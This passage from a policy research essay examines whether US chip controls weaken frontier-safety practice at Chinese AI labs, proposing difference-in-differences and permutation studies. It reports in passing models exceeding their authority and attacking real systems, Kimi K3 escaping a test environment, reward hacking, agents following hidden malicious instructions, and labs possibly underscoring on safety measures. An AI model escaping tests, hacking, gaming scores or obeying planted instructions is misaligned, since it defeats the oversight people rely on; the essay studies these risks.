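By October the Academy was also looking at frontier risk. Hu Naying, a deputy head of its safety governance department, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that some frontier models had exceeded their authority and attacked real systems when the Academy repeated other organisations' tests under particular conditions. She called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, but admitted that China's methods for evaluating high-risk autonomous abilities still needed work. The state can hardly require labs to pass such tests until its own testers have a settled method.

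The state may also lack the authority to test companies' models. The Shanghai AI Lab is perhaps China's most technically capable evaluator, but Asia Society found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release.

### The October 2026 draft as a test

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at hacking, escaping test environments or copying itself. Other advanced models would need a licence, which the ministries say they would grant automatically for open-source releases. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans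 AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

If weak regulation explains the labs' weak safety practice, they should respond to the draft even without new chips, and they seem to have done so. By 17 November, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had all released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities, though no new supply of chips had arrived in those weeks. Ding and Anderson link this to the draft.

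On 29 October, 13 days after the draft, a newsletter listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported Kimi's curbs on hacking. A lab can't remove hacking material from its training data and retrain a large model in 13 days, so Moonshot either suppressed the ability late in training or had decided on the change before the draft came out.

It might have decided earlier in anticipation of new rules, as other labs may have done. Asia Society mentions press reports from July that Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced models, but lab leaders told its staff that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Safety incidents could also have prompted the change. Kimi K3 had broken out of a British test environment over the summer, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed attacks by their own models. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before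 the draft.

Under any of these explanations, extra chips weren't necessary for these particular steps. But the steps don't show that the labs now test more for frontier risk, and the draft could even work against that in two ways:

- It exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that this gives labs a reason to rush out large models before the rule is final.
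- A model that ranks in the global top ten on any of several measures would need a licence, and one of those measures is safety performance. A lab could avoid some paperwork by not scoring too well.

Chip scarcity also affects which labs a rule covers. One trigger for a licence is training with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in California's law on frontier AI. In October, ChinaTalk estimated the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. If a regulator relied on compute alone, the shortage would leave every Chinese model outside the rule. The ministries also set a trigger of two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had already passed.

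If the ban on models that can hack or copy themselves becomes final, labs will need to know whether their models have those abilities. If they then start testing for them without getting more chips, a lack of chips was not what had kept them from testing. If they delay releases because the tests compete with training for chips, the shortage matters more than it has seemed so far.

### What more chips would change

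A simple way to state the prediction is that the scarcest ingredient limits safety work:

tests done = the smallest of (tests the chips allow, tests the staff can run, tests the managers ask for)

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Chips allow | Staff can run | Managers ask for | Tests done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Twice the chips | 400 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
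| A law requires 25 tests | 200 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| A law requires 150 tests | 200 | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| The same law, five times the testers, half the chips | 100 | 150 | 150 | 100 |

Doubling the chips changes nothing in the second row, because managers ask for only ten tests. In the last row, chips do limit testing. So even if a study finds that chips matter little today, they may matter more once the Chinese government requires serious tests and labs hire people to run them.

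The formula is too strict in one respect. AI agents can increasingly run tests themselves, so a lab with spare chips could do more testing with the same staff. But nobody would set up those agents at a lab whose managers didn't want the tests.

### Safety staff and what job advertisements show

None of the seven labs seems to publish the number of people who work on frontier safety. Qian's headcount figure, which puts DeepSeek at a twentieth of Anthropic's size, suggests that the number is small. If a basic testing team needs 20 people, that is 0.5 percent of a company with 4,000 employees but 10 percent of a company with 200. A small lab therefore has to devote a much larger share of its staff to the same testing, even if it has plenty of chips.

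The best public data on hiring come from *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), which draws on the careers pages of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. It compares the labs in eight areas of work, such as coding, robotics, speech and companion chatbots. Safety isn't one of the eight, but Wu and colleagues were studying business strategy and may not have looked for it.

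Searching the same advertisements for safety jobs with the word *anquan* would also turn up jobs for cybersecurity engineers and content moderators. A person would need to read each advertisement to count the jobs that involve testing for dangerous abilities or loss of control.

Wu and colleagues found a large difference in the experience required in advertisements for technical jobs, which averages 5.5 years at American labs and 1.6 at Chinese labs. Counting only advertisements that state a figure raises the Chinese average to 3.4. Part of the difference comes from Beijing pressing universities to place their graduates directly into jobs. The lack of experience probably matters for safety, because someone testing whether a model could help make a pathogen needs to know a lot about pathogens, and more chips wouldn't make up for a shortage of such people.

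Companies can build safety teams when they want to. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. ByteDance did this before the remote-access rule took effect, which at least shows that a Chinese company could expand its safety organisation under the earlier chip rules.

### Departures from Qwen

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, announced his resignation on 4 March 2026, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke at an emergency staff meeting that afternoon. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) lists others who left at about the same time, including Bowen Yu, who led post-training. This is the later stage of training in which labs usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

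The March departures removed experienced staff from Qwen without changing its supply of chips. If staff matter for safety, Qwen's safeguards should have weakened over the following months, but nobody seems to have published the same safety tests on Qwen models from before and after the departures. By November, Alibaba had reduced the hacking abilities of its flagship model and kept its weights private, despite losing Lin and Yu. Such management decisions may depend less on the research team than refusal training does.

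The chip shortage may also have driven these people out, in which case thin staffing would be partly an effect of the chip rules. Lin had complained in January that meeting delivery requirements used up most of his team's compute, and several Qwen employees told the Chinese news site 36Kr that the team had "far fewer resources than competitors". Qian's point that compute shortages hinder recruitment is also consistent with this explanation.

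But Willison thinks that a reorganisation was the trigger. Alibaba had apparently put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen, though Willison had not confirmed this. The researcher's move from a company with plenty of chips is evidence against the simple explanation that talent is fleeing a shortage. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, likewise came from OpenAI.

Alibaba's own decisions also affected how many chips Qwen had. The company has a large stockpile and a cloud business that sells computing power, so a team can be short of chips because managers assigned them elsewhere. Chip limits may have added to the frustration, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused the resignations.

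### Making culture testable

Yao is one of the few leaders of Chinese labs who have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk in any detail. In Hong Kong in November 2026, he said that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". His experience at OpenAI may have influenced Tencent's decision to limit Hy4, but the draft export ban came at about the same time, so their effects can't be separated in this case.

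Others talk about powerful AI without presenting it as a danger. In an interview with Interconnects (2025), Richard Bian of Ant Group's model team accepted that machine intelligence might one day exceed human intelligence. He compared the work to ships leaving Lisbon in the age of exploration, and said the team tried to follow the right direction and avoid mistakes "because we're so late".

Subtracting the effects of chips, open release and regulation doesn't show that company culture caused the rest of the weak safety practice at Chinese labs. The remainder also includes errors in the compute figures and the effects of causes nobody thought of. If "culture" just means this remainder, it can explain any result, so no evidence could count against it.

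The claim becomes testable if researchers measure culture separately, before they look at safety scores. Some possible indicators are below.

| Indicator | Where to look | What would count against culture as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Share of technical jobs in frontier safety | Careers pages, read monthly | Labs with a high share have no better safeguards a year later |
| Who has the power to delay a launch | Company policies, stock-exchange filings | Labs with a safety officer who can stop a launch test no more than others |
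| Time between the end of training and release | Model reports, interviews with staff | Labs that wait longer find and fix no more problems |
| Safety work that no rule requires | Reports from before a rule takes effect | Such work appears only after a lab gets more chips |

AI Frontiers reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing frontier risk with Concordia AI, as well as results from frontier-risk tests. The lab works under the same Chinese laws as the companies, and the chip rules apply to it too, which suggests that neither makes such work impossible. But the lab doesn't depend on sales, and its director, Zhou Bowen, has promoted safety research for years, so comparing it with the companies doesn't show whether its mission or its funding matters more.

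Promises are a poor indicator of culture because they are so easy to make. Thirteen Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Some of the signatories probably joined the rush to launch versions of OpenClaw the following month.

The chip rules could partly shape company culture. Labenz thinks Chinese start-ups worry less about frontier risk because they see themselves as followers, and scarce chips are one reason they are behind. If so, a lab's attitude should change as it nears the frontier. Researchers could check this by recording what each lab says and does about frontier risk at each release, along with how far its model trails the best American one.

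## Comparing the same labs before and after a rule change

DeepSeek and Meta differ in money, staff, regulators and habits, and most of those differences change slowly. A researcher can remove the slow-changing differences by comparing each lab with itself at an earlier date, because a company with a small safety team last year probably has a small one this year too. Other things still change in the months around a new chip rule, so the researcher also subtracts the change at labs that the rule didn't affect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

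### How the method works

Suppose the commuter arrives forty minutes later than usual on the day the city closes her bridge. A colleague who never uses the bridge arrives fifteen minutes later than usual, because a storm has slowed all the traffic. The storm probably cost the commuter about fifteen minutes too, so the closure cost her the other twenty-five:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (unaffected group after − unaffected group before)

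25 = 40 − 15

Comparing labs affected by the chip rule with labs that weren't isolates the rule's effect only if, without the rule, safety practice in both groups would have risen or fallen by the same amount. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. The groups don't have to start at the same level. The assumption would fail if Beijing began to demand more safety tests from one group than from the other in the same months that Washington cut off the chips. The comparison would then attribute to the chip rule a difference that Beijing's demands caused.

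Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the rule, which requires a long series of measurements. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index was only its fourth edition, so each lab has at most three earlier scores.

### An example from two editions of the safety index

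The institute's reviewers grade each company in six areas and average the results on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Three of the seven Chinese labs have scores in both of the latest editions. Meta and xAI are a natural comparison group because they started with similar scores and the chip rules don't restrict them.

| Lab | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
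| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Chinese average | 1.04 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Meta and xAI average | 1.135 | 0.985 | −0.15 |

The calculation takes one line:

−0.30 − (−0.15) = −0.15

The Chinese labs' scores fell 0.15 points more than the American labs', which is half the step from a D to a D+. That difference alone doesn't show that the chip rules caused it.

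But Washington did not tighten the chip rules in a way that could have caused this. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the December edition on 8 November 2025, and for the July edition on 3 June 2026. The main change to the US rules between those dates was the January decision to consider H200 sales, which formally loosened them but brought the labs few chips. The remote-access rule came five months after the July edition's cutoff. Since there was almost no rule change to measure, the −0.15 mostly shows how far the method can go wrong with these scores.

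The error can be larger than that, depending on which American companies are used for comparison. With Meta alone, the result is −0.52. With xAI alone, it is +0.22, which would mean the Chinese labs had improved relative to xAI. With all five American companies, it is −0.22.

The questionnaire that the institute sends to companies may explain part of this. Answering it counts as an indicator, and the answers give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. Meta, whose score rose, did not answer for the December edition but did for the July one. xAI, whose score fell, answered in December but not in July. Of the three Chinese labs, Z.ai answered both times, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer either time.

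The index also changed. The institute kept its 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and on military use of AI. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. If the new panel were equally stricter with every lab, subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove the effect, but it can't remove a change that affects one group more. In December the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires. In July the institute described full reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" when advising all three Chinese labs. If reviewers had come to give less credit for obeying the law, the Chinese scores would have fallen and the American ones would have barely changed.

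The grades for each area, from December to July, don't rescue the chip explanation either.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ to F | D to F | D to F | D to D+ | D to D− |
| Current harms | D to C− | D+ to C− | D+ to D− | D+ to D− | F to F |
| Safety frameworks | D− to D− | F to D− | F to F | D+ to C− | D+ to D |
| Existential safety | F to F | F to F | F to F | F to F | F to F |
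| Governance | D to F | D+ to D− | D to F | D to D+ | D to F |
| Information sharing | C− to D | D+ to D | C− to D− | D− to D+ | C to D |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, so a shortage of chips should show most there. All three Chinese labs fell to an F in this area. But Anthropic and OpenAI also fell, from B to C+, so the reviewers probably judged it more strictly in July. The Chinese labs also fell in governance and information sharing, which don't require chips. Z.ai and Alibaba improved on current harms, which includes benchmark tests of the models.

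### October 2022 and October 2023

A proper test needs a rule change that actually tightened the controls. The first, in October 2022, came too early, because DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet and the institute's first index was more than two years away. The October 2023 rule also came too early, because nobody was systematically scoring Chinese labs' safety at the time.

Researchers could still recover some of the missing "before" data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published model weights since 2023, and anyone with the files can run today's safety tests on them. Sending the same few hundred harmful requests to each model would show whether trained refusals got stronger or weaker around each rule. It would also let researchers check whether the labs had been changing in parallel before November 2026. This method would miss everything outside the weights, such as filters on a lab's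 own service or its unpublished internal tests.

The rule changes of 2023 affected every Chinese lab, though, so researchers would mostly have to compare the old models with American ones. Meta's Llama models are the obvious choice. They were also released openly, but they weren't subject to the Chinese regulations that came into force in August 2023, two months before the chip rule. A change in the Chinese models' refusals around that time could therefore come from either the regulations or the chip rule.

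### The H20 restriction of 2025

The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. If a lack of chips weakens safety work, that work should have declined in the spring and recovered in the autumn. Other causes, such as a change in company culture, would be unlikely to reverse at the same time, so a decline and recovery on this schedule would suggest that the chip restrictions were responsible.

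In July, however, Mint reported that Nvidia's own supply limits would keep it from meeting Chinese demand until the last quarter of the year at the earliest, and by then Beijing itself had restricted imports. The labs therefore lost supply once, with no clear recovery.

The loss was also small at first compared with the chips Chinese buyers already had. They had bought about 1.5 million H20s in roughly the eighteen months before the restriction. At the same average pace, three more months would have added 250,000, or a sixth of that total. The true figure may be higher because demand was growing quickly, but smugglers also replaced some of the missing chips.

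The shortage mainly affected labs' ability to run finished models. Mint found that the best-funded Chinese labs kept launching training runs similar in scale to Western ones. Labs would have had to split the chips that run finished models between safety tests and customers. Researchers would therefore want to know whether labs ran fewer tests between April and July, or switched off filters on their services at busy times, but ratings published twice a year can't show either.

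The restriction affected Chinese labs unequally, which allows a rough comparison between them. Moonshot and DeepSeek struggled to serve their users. Alibaba had its own cloud, and the Qwen3 model it released that July was about a quarter the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, so it needed much less computing power to run. If the shortage had damaged safety reporting, Moonshot and DeepSeek should have published less on safety than Alibaba. Judging by the model reports compared in *Beyond DeepSeek*, they published more. But writing up results takes few chips, and without a comparable count from 2024, this comparison can't show how the labs' reporting changed.

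### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The latest rule is a better candidate because it affects some Chinese labs, especially Moonshot and Alibaba, much more than others. All seven labs work under the same Chinese regulations, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing China with the United States.

American labs made it harder to copy their models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, in the same season, and this complicates the comparison. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, and it blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In October, Anthropic described how it had strengthened its defences,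 Tom's Hardware reports. Moonshot has denied that the performance of its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

The two labs most exposed to the chip rule are also among those Anthropic accused of distillation. If Moonshot's safeguards weaken in 2027, the chip rule and the distillation defences will both be possible causes. In an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, Shanghai venture capitalist Bob Chen said the two together amounted to a short-term "total lockdown".

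Distillation could also affect safety practice directly. A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up some of Claude's refusals along with its skills, so a lab that loses access to those answers might release a model that refuses less, even with as many chips as before. But distillation can also pass on dangerous skills, so losing access could instead make the lab's models less dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect.

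Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that defences against distillation would take effect sooner than limits on rented chips, because they interfere with the post-training used to update existing models. The chip limits would matter more for pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a new flagship. If he is right, an update released early in 2027 would mostly show the effect of the defences, while a new flagship would show the effects of both.

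Distillation defences complicate the before-and-after comparison. One person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that they were part of what had delayed GLM-5.5, the company's new flagship model. Comparing different labs may work better. Z.ai and DeepSeek have both reportedly had trouble with distillation defences, but neither seems to depend on overseas chips as heavily as Moonshot or Alibaba. If the defences hurt all four labs about equally, any difference between the two pairs would be due to the chip rule or something else that separates them.

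The rule's effect also has no single starting date, since new rentals began to fall through before it came into force and existing ones can continue until the licence deadline of 17 February 2027. Z.ai released an updated model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, four days after the rule came into force. Z.ai had almost certainly trained the model before the rule took effect, so GLM-5.4 would not be a valid "after" measurement.

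The rule might also affect the comparison group. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to a person who spoke to Reuters, and has tried harder to rent compute in Europe. Executives from Alibaba and Tencent told investors that they expect Chinese labs to rely more on domestic chips. If these companies buy Huawei chips that DeepSeek would otherwise have bought, the rule will have reduced DeepSeek's compute too. The gap between exposed and unexposed labs would then understate the rule's effect.

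Beijing's draft export ban of October 2026 came five weeks before the US rule. It applies to all Chinese labs, so in principle the subtraction removes its effect. But the ban could affect labs with the strongest hacking abilities more than others, and those may be the labs that used the most overseas chips.

### Whether a delay gives more time for testing

The most visible result so far is delay. The fullest account, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, relies on anonymous sources. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

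Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that six-month pace, its next major model, K4, would arrive in January 2027. One person familiar with the company estimated that K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. That is consistent with Moonshot's expectation that the gap between releases would double if it lost all its overseas computing. The company has reportedly already given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

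A longer gap between major releases could help safety. Suppose Moonshot had ten people testing models. They could spend 60 person-months on each major release if there were one every six months, and 120 if there were one every year. They could also learn from what happens to more capable American models in the meantime.

Whether Moonshot's testers can use the time depends on where the delay occurs. If Moonshot has too few chips to start training K4, its testers will have no new model to test until training ends. They can write tests and try them on K3, but Moonshot might still release K4 two weeks after finishing it. If Moonshot starts on time but trains slowly, it can save unfinished versions of K4, and testers can work on those for months.

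There is also a strong argument that delay makes testing worse. Investors who expected a model in January will be impatient by June, and a manager under that pressure may cut the last few weeks of work, when testing usually happens. Labs can also fill the gap with smaller releases. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and Moonshot has released K3.1 Pro since K3. Each of these updates can behave differently from the model before it and needs its own tests, so a delayed flagship may leave testers busier than before.

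On balance, the time between the end of training and release is more useful to track than the gap between releases, which is weak evidence by itself. A study should also count safety reports per release, not per year. If Moonshot's gap between releases doubled and it kept publishing one safety section with each model, the yearly count would halve even though its practice had not changed.

### Seven labs are very few

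Even if researchers measured safety practice perfectly and found that it fell most at Moonshot and Alibaba after the rule, they would still want to know how often that would happen by chance.

A permutation test answers this by reassigning the labels. The researchers pretend that two other labs were the exposed ones, say Tencent and MiniMax, and work out the result again. They repeat this for every possible pair. The p-value is the share of all the pairs that give a result at least as strong as the real one. There are 21 ways to choose two labs out of seven:

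(7 × 6) ÷ 2 = 21

The real pair is one of the 21, so the p-value can never be lower than:

1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.048

The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the conventional 0.05 limit for statistical significance. The test would give this value only if Moonshot and Alibaba had the two largest falls of the seven labs. If DeepSeek fell more than Alibaba, the p-value would be at least 2/21, or about 0.095.

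Unknown exposure makes this worse. Nobody has reported how MiniMax gets its chips. If researchers left it out, they would have six labs and 15 pairs, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.067, so no result could count as significant, however large the effect. The same test on the index scores from December and July gives a weak result, with a p-value of 0.3, because three of the ten ways to pick three labs out of those five give a difference of −0.15 or lower.

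A study this small would also miss many real effects. Suppose changes in safety scores normally vary between labs along a bell curve, and the rule lowers the two exposed labs' scores by one standard deviation, a typical size for those ordinary differences. The two exposed labs would then come out lowest only about a quarter of the time. If the effect were twice as large, they would come out lowest about three-fifths of the time. So we would learn little about whether the chip rules weaken safety from a study that finds nothing significant.

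Adding labs would help more than testing more models from each lab, which would make each lab's score more accurate but leave the number of labs the same. With twelve labs, four of them heavily exposed, there would be 495 ways to choose the exposed group, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.002. Xiaomi, Baidu and Ant Group are candidates, if someone can find out where they get their chips.

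Researchers could also rank the seven labs from most to least exposed. Seven labs can be put in 5,040 orders, so the ranking by exposure would be very unlikely to match the ranking by fall in safety perfectly by chance. But ranking the labs would need better data than anyone has published. The test also assumes that every lab was equally likely to be exposed, but it wasn't by chance that Moonshot rented abroad and DeepSeek moved to Huawei.

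### A study that could start now

Researchers have until 17 February 2027, when existing rentals will need licences, to record what the labs do while many of them still have their overseas chips. Judging by StealthBench, the measurements would cost little.

Two people should independently rate each lab's exposure to the rule, meaning its dependence on overseas chips, using only information from before the rule. They should publish the ratings before they see any safety scores. The main analysis should use these ratings even if some labs later get licences. The Commerce Department might favour customers who look responsible. If so, labs refused a licence would tend to have weaker safety practice already, and a study that counted only those labs as exposed could mistake that weakness for an effect of losing chips.

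The exclusion for recommender systems doesn't cover systems that include generative models (The Legal 500, *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue*, 2026), so ByteDance can't use it to train Doubao abroad. But ByteDance could move its recommendation work overseas, which would free chips in China for Doubao. The researchers should therefore run the analysis once with ByteDance as exposed and once without, and report both results.

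**Outcomes.** The study should measure some safety work that uses many chips and some that uses hardly any.

| Measure | Needs many chips? | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of dangerous-ability tests for each release | Yes | Model reports, interviews |
| Refusals on the hosted service, at busy and quiet hours | Partly | The same harmful requests, sent every month |
| Refusals of the downloaded model | Partly | The same requests, run on the researchers' own machines |
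| Published risk framework and reporting channel for staff | No | Company websites, saved on fixed dates |
| Time from the end of training to release | No | Model reports, interviews |

Researchers should save the hosted results first. A lab can change its service overnight without telling anyone, but downloaded weights stay as they are.

Independent test results would help, because a lab's own reports may change with what it wants to show. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a new public tracker from the start-up Gray Swan, which says it funds the evaluations itself. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, including tests of how often AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst at reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score, but so were open models from Nvidia,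 which has no shortage of chips. These scores are a useful baseline, because the labs trained those models before the rule could affect them. But they measure how models behave, and a lab can do more safety work without improving every score.

The Future of Life Institute's index is less suitable as the main outcome because it doesn't grade Moonshot, the lab with the most at stake. The next edition may also come too soon after the rule to show any effect, since the institute's website still listed the July edition as the latest on 2 December.

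**Comparison.** The main calculation should subtract twice, once across labs and once across kinds of safety work:

effect = (chip-heavy change − chip-light change at exposed labs) − (chip-heavy change − chip-light change at other labs)

For example, suppose that after the rule, exposed labs' scores fall by 12 points on chip-heavy measures and 4 on chip-light ones. At the other labs they fall by 5 and 3:

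(−12 + 4) − (−5 + 3) = −8 + 2 = −6

The extra subtraction removes anything that lowers all of a lab's scores together, such as a loss of money or a new manager who dislikes safety work. It doesn't remove the effect of distillation defences on refusals, so the researchers should also calculate the result without the two refusal measures. The subtraction could also hide a real effect of the controls, because if a shortage of chips takes up engineers' time, or reduces sales and therefore the whole safety budget, chip-light work will suffer too. The researchers should therefore report the simpler two-way difference as well.

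**Dates.** The schedule below follows the rule's deadlines and the expected releases.

| Date | Event | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to 16 February 2027 | Existing rentals continue | Collect all baseline measures and publish the analysis plan |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the rule close | Record any later change to the rule |
| 17 February 2027 | Licence deadline for existing data centres | Find out which labs lost access |
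| First quarter of 2027 or later | GLM-5.5 expected | Test within a week of release |
| Around the middle of 2027 | Kimi K4 expected, by one insider's estimate | Test within a week of release |
| End of 2027 | Study ends | Compare all labs, whatever they have released |

The comment deadline comes from The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The deadline matters because the rule is interim, and a higher threshold would change which labs count as exposed.

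Ending earlier would be a mistake. If the study closed in April, Moonshot, the lab most likely to show an effect, might have no new flagship to test and therefore no "after" measurement.

If the Commerce Department approves most of the licences, Moonshot and Alibaba will keep most of their overseas chips, and their safety practice will probably look much like other labs'. The researchers should then report that the rule removed too little compute to test the claim. They should decide in advance how large a loss would count as a test, for instance a quarter of a lab's training compute, so that nobody can choose the threshold after seeing the results.

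## Comparing labs with more and fewer chips

A study of the remote-access rule can't produce results before the end of 2027. Until then, researchers can compare labs with many chips to labs with few at a single point in time. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies whose compute supplies differ by a factor of about forty.

### How much compute each company has

| Company | Country | Index score (0 to 4.3) | Estimated compute (H100-equivalents) |
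|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | 1,190,000 |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | 1,583,000 |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | 996,000 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | Very roughly 70,000 |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | No total |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | 615,000 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No total |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | Roughly 40,000 |

The five American figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are for December 2025. Some are very uncertain. Google DeepMind could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

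There is much less evidence about the other four companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the data set starts with American developers because its researchers know them better. A separate Epoch AI count of who owns AI chips puts all Chinese companies in one group and leaves out smuggled chips.

Mistral's main site is a 44-megawatt data centre near Paris. Linklaters, a law firm that worked on the loan for the site, puts the number of chips at 13,800 Nvidia GB300s, while Nvidia mentions 18,000 GB200 systems. If each counts as 2.5 H100s, as the similar B200 does, the total is 34,500 or 45,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI gets about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and at that ratio Mistral would have about 40,000.

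Epoch AI found from Z.ai's accounts that the company spent $192 million on compute in the first half of 2025, a rate of $384 million a year. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion that year, so Z.ai may have had about an eighteenth of Anthropic's compute. This estimate assumes that both companies paid the same price per chip and grew equally fast, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Alibaba has far more computing infrastructure than Z.ai, but its AI lab doesn't get all of it. The lab would need 22 percent of all the compute that ChinaTalk counted for China in April to match xAI. Lin Junyang, who then led Qwen, said in January that American labs had one to two orders of magnitude more compute than Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. If the American lab is OpenAI, a Chinese lab would have between 17,000 and 174,000 H100-equivalents.

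Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, but there is no figure for the company's total chip supply. The site also reports that investigators have looked into whether DeepSeek obtained restricted Nvidia hardware through Singapore.

### xAI and Mistral

At the end of 2025, xAI had roughly as much compute as all the chips smuggled into China by then, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. It still scored 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba, and the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A shortage of chips can hardly explain the apparent lack of a team, since xAI's owner, SpaceX, has since begun renting out some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

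xAI therefore rules out the idea that plentiful compute is enough to produce good safety practice. Meta makes the same point from another direction. Epoch AI's ranges for Meta and xAI overlap, so the two could have had about the same compute, but Meta scored 1.32. That gap of 0.67 points is wider than the whole spread among the five lowest-scoring companies.

Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, and it scored 0.33, the lowest of the nine. A lab can therefore have weak safety practice without being under an embargo. Like most of the Chinese labs, Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. The index's reviewers also found that its leaders consistently play down frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

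But Mistral doesn't rule out scarcity as a cause, because it has few chips too. It has about a fifteenth of xAI's compute, for lack of money rather than because of US rules. If scarcity weakens safety, we would expect Mistral to score low. Together, the two companies are consistent with scarce chips being one of several things that can lower a score.

Neither case shows that the chip rules have no effect. Labs that the rules don't affect can have weak safety practice for other reasons, and the rules can still make practice at the labs they do affect weaker than it would have been. To know whether chip supply affects safety practice at xAI, we would have to observe xAI with fewer chips.

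Mistral may provide a small test of how compute scarcity affects safety practice without an embargo. It wants 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, about four and a half times what it has now. If its compute grows and its safety practice doesn't change, that would be evidence against the scarcity explanation. An improvement would be harder to interpret, because a company that can pay for 200 megawatts can also pay for more safety staff.

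### Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek

Alibaba is much richer than Z.ai, but their scores differ by only 0.01. This is evidence against a close link between a company's overall resources and its score, at least among Chinese labs. It is weaker evidence about compute, because Qwen's share of Alibaba's chips may not be much larger than Z.ai's supply.

Two effects could also be cancelling out. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire and Alibaba didn't. If Alibaba's extra chips raised its score by 0.2 and not answering lowered it by 0.2, the two companies would get about the same score even though chips mattered.

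The reviewers cite safety work by both Alibaba's Qwen team and its security team. At Z.ai, they cite safety research built into its products and some ability to respond to incidents. Z.ai therefore managed some safety work with far less money than Alibaba.

DeepSeek scored 0.47, a little over half of Z.ai's score, though both are Chinese start-ups that publish their weights and complain of too few chips. Chinese regulation and the chip rules therefore cannot by themselves determine a lab's score. Something else accounts for the gap of about 0.4 points, and DeepSeek's failure to answer the questionnaire may be part of it. DeepSeek may also be shorter of chips than Z.ai, which would support the scarcity explanation, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it is.

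### The rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how well the order of the companies by compute agrees with their order by score. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. It suits these data because it needs only the order of the companies, not exact amounts of compute.

The order of the last four companies by compute is partly guesswork. The table puts Alibaba ahead of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

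| Company | Rank by compute | Rank by score | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | 1 |
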